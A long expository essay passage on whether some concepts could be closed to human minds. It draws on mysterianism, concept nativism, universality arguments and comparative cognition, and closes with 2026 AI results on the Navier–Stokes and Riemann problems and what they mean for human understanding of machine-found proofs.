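Boudry and colleagues use quantum mechanics to argue against McGinn. If bewilderment is a sign that a subject is closed to us, then quantum mechanics is closed to us, and we can have an extremely accurate theory of a closed subject. If it is not, then our bewilderment about consciousness is also weak evidence that consciousness is closed to us. They add that physicists develop a feel for quantum mechanics. Beginners have to trust the mathematics, but experts often sense that a result is wrong before they find the mistake.

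The disagreement over how to interpret quantum mechanics can be explained without assuming that some concept is closed to human minds. People understand the pilot-wave and many-worlds theories well enough to argue about them, but they lack an experiment that could decide between them. Every current interpretation may also be wrong, and the right one may require a concept that nobody has. The debate would probably look much the same in that case.

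### Can humans already express every concept?

Fodor also argued that nobody can learn a fundamentally new concept. Suppose a child is learning the made-up word "dax" from examples. She guesses that a dax is anything small or red, and checks whether the guess fits. But she could not have made the guess unless she could already think "small or red". If all concept learning works like this, it can never increase what a mind can express, so whatever our original concepts cannot express is closed to us.

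Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, accept that learning adds no expressive power in principle, but for a much more optimistic reason:

1. The mind is a computation. Concepts are part of the mind, so they are computations too.
2. A universal system can express every possible computation.
3. Human minds are universal. For example, people can learn programming languages and reason about what programs do.
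4. Human minds can therefore already express every possible concept, and there is no expressive power left to gain.

The basic elements of such a mind need not be concepts. In a system called Rule 110, the elements are black and white squares in a row. Eight rules determine each square's next colour from its current colour and its two neighbours' colours. With a suitable starting pattern, the system can carry out any computation. The concept "dachshund" might similarly consist of many simple operations that have nothing to do with dogs. Learning it would mean selecting one of the computations the mind could express.

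Rule and Piantadosi recognize that real minds have limited memory, and they explain how a mind can, in practice, learn to express things it could not express before. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once, but needs six to express some concept. If it first names two groups of three symbols, it can express the concept with just those two names.

People who think experience is more than computation will reject step 1, perhaps because of cases like Nordby's. Step 3 has a different weakness. Turing's clerk needs paper to be universal, so our ability to follow a universal system's rules shows what we can compute with paper, not what we can think. Rule and Piantadosi say they mean more than following rules, and that humans can devise and analyse virtually any computation. But people needed decades and a proof checker to analyse all the Turing machines with five states.

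Even if step 4 is true, we may be able to express a concept without being able to find it. Fodor (1983) warned in *Modularity of Mind* that even if a process can in principle be built from simple operations, there may be no way to learn it from experience. If the shortest definition of a concept takes 1,000 bits, it is one of about 10³⁰¹ strings of that length. Rule and Piantadosi agree that selecting the right one takes a lot of information. They also discuss Deigan's (2022) suggestion that a mind has a concept only if it can reliably bring it up as a hypothesis, a standard by which we lack nearly all the concepts we could express.

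People can miss a very simple concept. In the 1990s the linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli taught an invented language to a man with an extraordinary talent for languages and to a group of volunteers. The language emphasized a sentence by adding an ending to its third word, whatever that word was. Neither the man nor the volunteers worked out the rule, although it requires only counting to three. They were apparently looking for the kind of rule that human languages have. Anybody can understand this rule once they hear it, so it is not closed to us, but a more complicated rule of an equally unfamiliar kind might never occur to anyone.

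Naming groups of symbols also does not solve every memory problem. Suppose a definition has a million parts and no repeated patterns. If we name each group of five parts, then each group of five names, and so on, we need only nine levels but about 250,000 names. A typical 20-year-old American knows about 42,000 words. A person could still look up the names on paper and apply the definition correctly, but would not have the concept in mind the way we have the concept of a dog.

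Someone who can hold a definition in mind may still not understand why it works. A doctor could memorize a page-long formula that correctly predicts from a brain scan whether a person is in pain, use it every day, and still wonder why people whose brains satisfy it are in pain. So even if we could run a program for applying any of a superintelligence's concepts, we might not understand what the superintelligence understood.

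### Evidence for a concept nobody can explain

No one can give an example of a closed concept, because explaining it to us would show that it was not closed. But we can sometimes know that things of a certain kind exist without being able to produce one. As *Mysterianism Revisited* (McGinn, 2014) puts it, "We can speak of what we cannot know." For instance, we know that there are infinite decimals that no program can print.

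Boudry and colleagues object that McGinn can't be so sure humans are unable to understand consciousness unless he knows what consciousness is like, how the human mind works and why the two don't fit. He would also have to show that no combination of tools, including those nobody has invented yet, could help. This is a good argument against his certainty, but it doesn't make closure unlikely.

Past failure to solve a problem is weak evidence about whether humans can solve it. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn's papers in the London Review of Books, Fodor notes that seemingly hopeless problems have sometimes been solved when somebody had a good idea. According to *Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction* (2021), Chomsky sees growing agreement among researchers as a key sign that our capacity for science is at work. A field whose researchers never came to agree might therefore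 be beyond human understanding, but they might also just lack data or be asking a confused question.

Another mind could provide better evidence. The colour-blind man who tested his friend with two balls had good reason to believe in a difference he could not see. Suppose an AI system sorted materials into two groups using a new term that it could not explain to us. If a separately trained system learned the term from examples and sorted a thousand new materials the same way, and the groups later behaved differently in experiments, we would have to conclude that the term stood for something real. If people still could not apply it after years of good teaching, it might be closed to them. But its definition might just be too long for human memory, which would be a difference in degree.

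### Philosophical questions

Such tests would not work for much of philosophy, where there is often no experiment to run and no proof from premises everyone accepts. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, 52% accepted or leaned towards the view that the mind is physical, and 32% the view that it is not.

Philosophers do sometimes agree, however. Many used to think that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose you look at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief about the time is true and you have a good reason for it, but you do not know what time it is. Bertrand Russell described a case like this in 1948, and most philosophers gave up the definition after Edmund Gettier used similar examples against it in 1963. They needed no experiment, and it takes only a minute to see the point. They still have not agreed on a better definition.

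So part of greater philosophical ability might be finding many more such examples. Another part might be seeing through common errors. In one survey from the early 1990s, for example, people said they would pay about the same amount on average to save 2,000 birds ($80), 20,000 birds ($78) or 200,000 birds ($88). The greatest achievement would be a new concept that ended an old dispute because both sides, after learning it, could see what they had got wrong.

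The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. One of his reasons is that humans seem to have acquired some philosophical knowledge even though evolution did not select them for it. He also thinks that people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce, so human philosophers could help train systems somewhat better than themselves, these could judge the next generation, and so on. But he concedes that the most skilful possible Kantian might be no better or worse a philosopher than the most skilful possible utilitarian. In that case, making the systems more skilful would not tell us which was right.

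Bentham's Bulldog prefers a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman to train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. We would then see which did best on questions we can check, such as forecasts, and trust its answers on philosophy. The difficulty is the same as with the election poll. Two ways of reasoning could agree on every question we can check and still disagree about whether pain is the only thing that is bad in itself, and we could not learn which to trust by checking more questions.

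## Is greater intelligence more than speed, memory and knowledge?

Many of the advantages people expect a superintelligence to have are easy to understand. Computers are fast, they can store a great deal, and one program can run on many machines at once. A stronger claim is that some mind could be better than ours even if it worked at the same speed and had the same facts.

### Three forms of superintelligence

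Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways in which a mind could far exceed ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group, summarizes them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, like the people in a company.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are.

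Faster minds, or more of them, produce more of the same kind of thinking. A mind that thinks like a person but 1,000 times as fast does 1,000 years of human work in a year, which people could also do given 1,000 years. The guide adds that a fast enough single mind could usually replace a collective by doing its members' work in sequence.

Only quality superintelligence would involve something more. Bostrom compares it to the difference between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental ability. For example, some people cannot recognize faces, although they see and think as quickly as anyone else. All humans may lack other abilities that nobody misses because nobody has ever had them. In an essay for Edge, Bostrom wrote that such "qualitative" advantages may matter even more than processing power and memory, though they are harder to predict.

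However, the guide's summary covers only what humans cannot do "in practice". Bostrom accepts that a person could in principle work through the steps of any program, so a quality superintelligence might still differ from us only in degree. He also thinks each of the three forms could eventually create the other two.

### The chimpanzee argument

The main reason to take quality superintelligence seriously is that something like it seems to have happened before. A human brain has roughly three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, of the same kinds, and our ancestors split from theirs only about six or seven million years ago. Yet no chimpanzee has ever discovered algebra, and it seems none would even if it lived forever. If such a modest change in brains made all of mathematics and science possible, another might make possible fields that we cannot imagine.

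We also have little reason to think that human brains are close to the best possible. Humans were the first species on Earth able to build a civilization. If evolution increases intelligence slowly, the first species able to do this is probably only just intelligent enough.

But humans and chimpanzees differ in more than their brains. An engineer who designs a rocket relies on thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, and chimpanzees have nothing comparable. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children and to adult and young apes. The children did about as well as chimpanzees in tasks about space, quantities and causes, but were right about twice as often in social tasks, such as copying a solution they had been shown. If most of the gap comes from learning from others, much of our advantage over chimpanzees is simply more knowledge.

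Bostrom points out that small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers also have skills far beyond those of apes, without taking part in any large civilization. This helps his case, but hunter-gatherers still inherit language and techniques from their ancestors.

### What apes make of "same" and "different"

Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because something must explain why humans have so much of it. Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that our minds differ from those of other animals in degree, not in kind. *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues that he was wrong. According to the paper, animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as two objects looking alike, but only humans reinterpret these relations in terms of abstract roles and hidden causes. A preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing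 like a doghouse.

Many of the relevant experiments use a matching task. An animal that sees the pair AA has to choose BB rather than CD, and one that sees EF has to choose GH rather than JJ. Some chimpanzees, orangutans and gorillas can do this. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass without any concept of sameness, by judging how varied each pair is and choosing the one about as varied as the pair it was shown.

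An experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues in 2001 supports this explanation. Two baboons and two people learned the task with displays of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. When the researchers reduced the sample to two icons, the people did as well as before. The baboons did too when the two icons were alike, but they did no better than chance when the icons differed. Entropy measures the variety in a display, and it is 4 bits for 16 different icons, 1 bit for two different icons, and zero for identical icons. An animal that judges only the amount of variety would find it much harder to tell 1 bit from zero than 4 bits from zero. People apparently treat any difference as "different".

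Two baboons are a small sample. *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (Bownds, 2008) reports that most of the published comments on Penn and colleagues' paper opposed it vigorously. Several cited flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, thought Penn and colleagues might be dismissing animals' abilities too quickly, although his own experiments had supplied some of their evidence about variety. In 2015 he and colleagues in Moscow reported that two crows passed the matching task with pairs after learning only to match individual items. But the crows might have been comparing the amount of variety in each pair.

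Others accept that humans are exceptionally good at reasoning about relations but explain it differently. Gentner and Christie (2008) think this ability and language strengthen each other. Children use comparisons to learn words, and the words help them notice further relations. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) argues that humans needed no special new mechanism, only a larger general capacity to process information. An example in OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, shows how this could work. An animal has to remember at least four items to recognize the pattern ABAB, so a small difference in memory, between three items and four, can determine whether it recognizes the pattern at all.

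If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, even more capacity might take a mind past further thresholds, as the chimpanzee argument suggests. But people can get past some memory thresholds without a larger brain. Someone who can't keep a pattern of fifty letters in mind can write it down, which no wild chimpanzee can do.

Penn and colleagues' view fits better with the idea that humans passed the last important threshold. They think human minds come much closer than other animals' minds to a physical symbol system, which stores symbols and transforms them by rules, as a computer does. Allen Newell, who developed this notion, regarded such a system as a universal machine. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, likewise calls the gap between humans and chimpanzees a "zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated", and lists symbolic language first among the things that separate us. A species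 that already has language cannot repeat the step of acquiring it, but that does not rule out some other step of equal importance, which we would be unlikely to foresee.

### The threshold reply

Deutsch gives the most general version of the claim that no higher level remains. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that systems often become universal in a single jump. Roman numerals needed new symbols for larger and larger numbers. Ten digits and a rule about their positions let people write every whole number, so no later system could write more. He thinks humans similarly became "universal explainers", able to explain anything that anyone can explain.

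In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch adds that no program can be more than a general intelligence, because no program can exceed the abilities of a universal machine. The chip in his washing machine is also universal, given enough memory. He says such a machine lacks knowledge, so it could speak any language only if it were given a program for doing so.

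His washing machine example also shows that universality is not enough, because the chip is as universal as a brain but explains nothing. Deutsch needs a second claim, that humans already run a program that can create every possible explanation, and this does not follow from any theorem about computers. He argues that a part of nature closed to human explanation would be no different from magic to us. But something can follow strict laws and still look like magic to a creature that cannot grasp them, as a car presumably does to a dog.

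The physicist Stephen Wolfram reached a similar conclusion from experiments with simple programs. According to his "principle of computational equivalence", published in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. If he is right, a superintelligence and a human brain are on the same level, but so is the weather, so equivalence in this sense doesn't imply a similar ability to prove theorems. The principle is also a conjecture with at least some exceptions, since mathematicians have constructed problems that no program can solve but that are easier than the halting problem.

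The LessWrong post *Are Human Brains Universal?* makes the claim about civilizations instead of individuals. In the post, "universal" means able to learn, eventually, any real-world subject that another agent can learn. Human civilization can build aircraft and rockets, which a chimpanzee civilization could never do. The author cannot think of anything similarly useful that a superintelligence could do but people, without building advanced AI, could not do before the end of the universe.

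But failing to think of an example is weak evidence that none exists. A chimpanzee comparing itself with an ant might have been equally sure that nothing lay beyond its abilities, and could not have named rockets as a counterexample. The author also grants that a machine with a larger working memory might learn abstractions too large for a human brain.

### A billion years with pencil and paper

Suppose you have a printout of a superintelligence's program and all the paper you need, and you carry out the program by hand for a billion years. At one operation a second, you will complete about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which a leading AI chip from 2022 could do in half a minute. Suppose that this is enough to finish, and that your last step is to write down "Goldbach's conjecture is true". Do you then know that it is true?

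You know that the program gave this answer. If you have good reason to trust the program, you also know the result, in the way you know the height of a mountain from an atlas. If the program printed a proof as well, you can check it and then need to trust only your own checking. But you may still have no idea why the conjecture is true, since you might have spent the whole time copying symbols without realizing that they had anything to do with numbers.

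The philosopher John Searle used a similar case in 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following an English rulebook. Searle concluded that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer that followed the same rules wouldn't either. Many philosophers reply that the man, the rulebook and the notes together form a system that understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the man himself doesn't understand it.

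Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook, so that the whole system would be inside him. No one could memorize a large AI model. A model containing a trillion numbers, printed 500 to a page, would fill two billion pages.

About 12 million people working in succession, each for an 80-year lifetime, could do the billion years of work. Each would leave instructions for the next, as in Turing's version with the note. The last clerk might copy only three symbols before announcing the result. It would be strange to say that this clerk understands a proof that took a billion years, and the earlier clerks never saw the answer.

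Even a chimpanzee might be able to follow the instructions of Rogozhin's universal machine. Each of the 22 instructions specifies what to write, where to move and which state to enter, given the present symbol and state. Chimpanzees can learn rules of the form "if you see this, choose that", so a trainer might be able to teach one all 22. Nobody has tried, as far as we know. If it worked, the chimpanzee could carry out any effective procedure, yet it would not understand algebra. The ability to follow simple rules would therefore not be what separates us from chimpanzees, and it would not guarantee that we can understand everything a superintelligence can.

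Deutsch could reply that he means a brain with extra speed and memory, not a clerk with paper. If surgeons gradually connected your brain to better hardware, and its results came to you as easily as your own memories do, you might come to understand the proof. But you would have become a much more capable mind, and perhaps a chimpanzee could too with enough of the same treatment. Even if we could grow into a superintelligence, that would not show that we can understand its thoughts as we are now.

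### Why people differ in what they master

If everyone has the same universal ability, we need to explain why some people master quantum physics and others struggle with fractions. Deutsch thinks people differ in their knowledge and interests, and perhaps in speed and memory, but not in what they could eventually understand.

Differences in speed can explain a lot. In a 2007 study of Argentine chess players, Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli reported that one player had reached master level after about 3,000 hours of practice and another after more than 23,000. If a subject takes a fast learner ten years, someone eight times slower would need 80, which hardly anybody can spend on it. But some players in the study had practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters, and the study could not show whether more time would have helped them.

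More time does not always help. Suppose Anna learns ten facts a day and forgets 1% of what she knows each day. At 1,000 facts, she forgets as many as she learns, so her total stops growing. Bea learns at the same rate but forgets only 0.1% a day, so she can approach 10,000 facts. If understanding a subject requires knowing 5,000 facts at once, Bea will understand it in about two years, but Anna never will, however long she lives.

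Anna can still write every fact in a notebook and use it to check what Bea tells her. If added memory would close a gap, the gap is only one of degree. Whether Anna and Bea differ in kind in what they can understand therefore depends on whether a notebook counts as added memory or the memory has to be in Anna's head.

Treating universality as all or nothing raises another problem. Some people have such severe intellectual disabilities that they never learn to speak. If they are not universal explainers, the boundary separates some humans from others, and someone who believes in it should be able to say roughly where it lies. If there is no sharp boundary, the ability to explain things comes in degrees, and another mind might have more of it than any human.

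### Weak and strong automata

Yampolskiy tries to show with automata theory that we could not understand some of a superintelligence's explanations. The theory classifies machines by the patterns they can recognize. For example, a machine with 100 internal states and no other memory cannot always tell whether a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing ones. There are 101 possible numbers of opening brackets from 0 to 100, so at least two of them, say 30 and 70, leave the machine in the same state. If 30 closing brackets follow, it will give the same answer in both cases, and that answer will be wrong in one of them.

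A machine avoids this problem if it can add a token to a pile for each opening bracket and remove one for each closing bracket. Chomsky's 1956 hierarchy of languages corresponds to four classes of machine, from finite automata, which have a fixed amount of memory, at the bottom to Turing machines, which have an unlimited tape, at the top. Each class can recognize patterns that the one below it cannot.

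Yampolskiy thinks the gap between humans and superintelligence is roughly like the gap between finite automata and Turing machines. A person can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. He grants that the machine's memory would still be finite, and that with infinite time humans would belong to the same class as the machine.

Once he grants this, the hierarchy no longer supports his conclusion. A computer with a trillion bits of memory has at most 2 to the power of a trillion states, so it fails on a long enough row of brackets, just as the small machine failed on 70. Humans, laptops and superintelligences are all finite automata without outside storage, and they can all do what a Turing machine does if they have unlimited paper or tape.

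Differences in working memory still matter in practice. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" is a grammatical English sentence, but most people cannot follow it, though they can work out on paper that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat and the rat died. A mind with a larger working memory might read sentences nested fifty levels deep as easily as we read a newspaper, and find connections between their parts that we would miss.

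Yampolskiy also cites his earlier argument that a human mind, which has finitely many states, can never fully understand a mind with many more. But the number of states is a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. Anyone who understands a mechanical counter with six dials also understands one with enough dials to have more possible states than a human brain.

He also argues that no human could understand a concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored so high. But IQ tests compare people with each other. On the usual scale, the average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points, so about one person in 10²³ would score 250 or higher. Only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so there is nobody to compare such a score with.

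### Is intelligence one quantity?

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that does not depend on humans. It rates an agent, meaning anything that observes and acts, by how well it does in every environment that a program can simulate. Each environment gives the agent rewards that add up to at most 1. The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Simpler environments therefore get more weight, as in Solomonoff's method of prediction.

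The weights matter so much that an agent gains more from improving its score by 0.001 in an environment with a 10-bit program than from going from complete failure to a perfect score in one with a 20-bit program. Program lengths also depend on the choice of universal machine. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a suitable choice can make very different agents score well, and concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

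Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, take from the measure the idea that machine intelligence forms a continuum, but they say they do not use it literally. This way, nobody has to set an exact score at which superintelligence begins. Their rough standard is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. Without the date limit, the experts could pass any test by building a superintelligence and asking it.

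Intelligence may have sharp thresholds even if it is measured by a continuous score. For example, a pupil's average mark may hardly change on the day she first understands what an equation is. The top of the scale also differs in kind from the rest. The ideal agent with the highest score, which Hutter named AIXI, is not computable, so real machines can only approximate it.

In Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), the psychologist Steven Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He defines intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal in an environment, so he thinks there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expects better and better "gadgets" for particular tasks, but no all-powerful superintelligence.

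Aaronson admitted that he had no good definition and instead described a hypothetical computer simulation of Albert Einstein's brain that runs 1,000 times as fast as the original. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later. Thousands of such simulations, working together with simulations of other great thinkers, would soon leave ordinary humans little to do but understand their results and put them into practice.

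Pinker objected that Einstein was not especially wise about politics, and that running a simulation of him a thousand times faster would achieve little because the number of possible theories grows exponentially. Aaronson answered the second point convincingly. The simulation would already have Einstein's talent for ignoring most of the wrong theories, and the extra speed would add to it. Pinker was right, though, that the simulation would have to wait for experiments, and at that speed a month in the laboratory would feel like 83 years.

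Aaronson's example shows that a superintelligence could be far ahead of us without a new kind of thought. The one in his example is a speed or collective superintelligence, and a human could have had each of its ideas.

Pinker's expectation of separate gadgets has not held up well. According to Genewein and colleagues, leading AI models had by 2026 produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language, and discovered nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. Most of these results came from general-purpose models. But a system can be good at many things without a single quantity explaining all its abilities.

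*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) accepts that general intelligence exists, as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but denies that we can rank all minds by it. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in practical tasks, and system B scores 60 in both. If the two count equally, A wins by 65 to 60. If practical tasks count for 70%, B wins by 60 to 55. Any choice of weights is somewhat arbitrary, and there are far more than two kinds of task.

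Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and worse than humans in others. It would sometimes show brilliant insights and make silly mistakes in the same area. If they are right, neither a silly mistake nor a high score on an IQ test would prove whether a system has general intelligence.

Humans are not better than chimpanzees at every mental task. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed five numerals on a screen for about a fifth of a second and then covered them. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu touched the covered numerals in the right order about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for university students. Two people later matched him after a lot of practice.

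This weakens the idea that intelligence is a ladder, with chimpanzees, humans and superintelligence on successive rungs. It does not make superintelligence impossible, since a mind that outperforms us at virtually every task is ahead of us however we weight the tasks. But an AI system could reach many truths that humans miss and still miss some that humans find easily.

### What human limits do to human thought

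*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) argues that much of what we regard as intelligence is a way of coping with three limits: our limited time, the fixed computing power of a single brain, and our inability to copy the contents of one brain into another.

People live for less than a million hours, so we have to learn from few examples. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens, or pieces of text. If each token were a word, someone speaking without a break would need more than 5,000 years to say them all. We can learn from so much less partly because we start with useful expectations about the world, some of which come from evolution.

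Our limited computing power makes us divide problems into parts. A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and in 2010 researchers used computers to prove that 20 moves are always enough to solve it. The fastest human solvers use about 50. They memorize a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work towards intermediate goals, such as completing one side. A short booklet can explain their methods, but the shortest solutions follow no pattern that anybody could summarize so briefly. Griffiths concludes that a mind with enough computing power would not need intermediate goals, because it could plan the whole solution at once.

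Humans cannot copy their thoughts directly, so they need language, teaching and institutions to pass on what they learn. AI systems can share data and copy what one has learned to the others. They might therefore lack some features of human thought without being less intelligent.

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence, whose view Genewein and colleagues discuss, thinks people form deep concepts because they can take in and pass on so little information compared with what their brains process. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data may have less need to simplify, so it might never learn to form such concepts, or might form very different ones. More memory and faster communication could then leave a mind with fewer general ideas than we have. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human data seem able to reason with human concepts, at least to some extent, but they consider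 it unclear whether this is enough.

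## Finding, checking and understanding what machines discover

By the end of 2026, AI systems had produced several proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. For each one we can ask what found it, what certified it and whether any human understood it. In the past, the mathematician who found a proof normally understood it, and other mathematicians certified it by reading it.

People and a computer first divided the work of finding, checking and understanding a proof in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries always differ. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then checked that the smallest map needing a fifth colour could not contain any of them, so no such map exists. The computer did work too tedious for people, but people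 had devised the strategy and could explain it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that Haken remarked two years later that the computer could have printed the whole proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, but that nobody wanted to see it.

### A counterexample from another field

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points. A grid with a spacing of a fifth of a unit gives more, because two points are one unit apart when they differ by 5 steps in one direction, or by 3 steps in one direction and 4 in the other. Most points then have 12 partners, which gives about 6n pairs. Other grids give 8n, 16n and so on, but the number of pairs per point grows very slowly. Erdős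 conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that for large n the number of pairs stays below n^1.001, and below n to the power of any other fixed number above 1.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose models had found arrangements that break this limit. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that they reach about n^1.014 pairs for infinitely many n. For a million points that formula gives only 1.2 million pairs, fewer than the plain grid, but for large enough n it gives more pairs than any grid. The model replaced the grid with points from more complicated number systems, using 1960s theorems from a different branch of mathematics. Outside mathematicians confirmed the proof in the ordinary way, by reading it, and understood it well enough to publish their own explanation.

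In August 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers surveyed what such systems had achieved. Gamburd reports that Gowers found their successes were mostly counterexamples, and attributed them to wide knowledge and the ability to explore many paths that people would have thought unlikely to work. The unit-distance result fits this description well. Both advantages are differences in degree, since a geometer could have learned the same theorems and, with enough time, tried the same path.

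### What OpenAI claimed about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have wanted to know whether a motion that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. Viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly, tends to even out the motion, but nobody knew whether it always prevents such a breakdown. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, which requires proving any one of the four statements in its official formulation of the problem.

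| Statement | Space | Outside force | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every smooth start leads to a smooth motion forever |
| B | Repeating, like a tiled pattern | None | The same as A |
| C | Unbounded | A smooth force is allowed | Some smooth start and force lead to a breakdown |
| D | Repeating | A smooth force is allowed | The same as C |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claims to prove C and D. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. C does not contradict A, because A concerns only fluids with no outside force. The result therefore settles the problem as the institute stated it, but leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026),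 a mathematical paper written soon afterwards, still treats that case as unsolved.

We can use the equations to calculate the outside force that any given motion would need. The hard part is to find a motion whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth. A much simpler equation shows how this can happen. Suppose a speed x changes according to x′ = x² + f, where x′ is the acceleration and f is the outside force. A speed of 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at time t = 1. At t = 0.9 it is 10 and the acceleration is 100, and at t = 0.99 it is 100 and the acceleration is 10,000. The acceleration always equals x², so the force is zero throughout. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches long and thin. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous, but they cancel precisely enough to leave only a smooth force.

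People had already done much of the groundwork. Gamburd says Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent several years constructing similar breakdowns with pencil and paper for ideal fluids, which have no viscosity. Alpöge, who later announced the Riemann proof, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University extended this work with AI assistance. Gamburd counts both projects among the sources of OpenAI's proof. OpenAI denies that its researchers or AI agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

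OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the institute's problems. It gave the different statements to separate groups of agents, which were copies of an unreleased model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that an ideal fluid can break down with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them this proof and passed useful ideas between the groups. A group of about 10,000 agents finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Together, the agents did about a century of continuous work. Another model spent 17 hours writing and checking a version in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

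In *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in science, Jedlička (2026) writes that the human researcher's role can shrink to setting a goal, then prompting and supervising the system. OpenAI's researchers did somewhat more than this, because they also decided to concentrate on this problem once the ideal-fluid proof had made it look promising, and they arranged the exchange of ideas.

The written proof is 166 pages long, and the Lean version has 616,000 lines. When Gamburd wrote his essay, shortly after the announcement, nobody had publicly claimed to have read all 166 pages. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result anyway. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the problem as having "apparently been settled". The institute has not announced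 a decision about the prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper in which they claim that a viscous fluid can also break down with no outside force. The proof relies on a numerical certificate, which, according to Hindustan Times, they had not yet released. Two days later, the newspaper's *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked the claim.

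### Two tests for something more

Gowers also proposed testing whether AI systems can prove theorems by new and surprising methods that come to seem natural and beautiful in hindsight. The Navier–Stokes proof is still close to what he described in August, because it disproves a hoped-for result by constructing a single counterexample. The October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has the same form, but its counterexample is an algorithm instead of a fluid.

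The Riemann Hypothesis is a different kind of problem because no example could prove it. It says that infinitely many special points, the nontrivial zeros of Riemann's zeta function, all lie on one line. A single zero off that line would have refuted it. By 2021 computers had confirmed it for trillions of zeros, which brought nobody closer to a proof. Alpöge and Claude worked on their proof for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps.

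This goes beyond finding counterexamples, but nobody can say yet whether it meets Gowers's test, because people have to understand a method before it can seem natural to them. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2 December 2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says that no human fully understands the proof.

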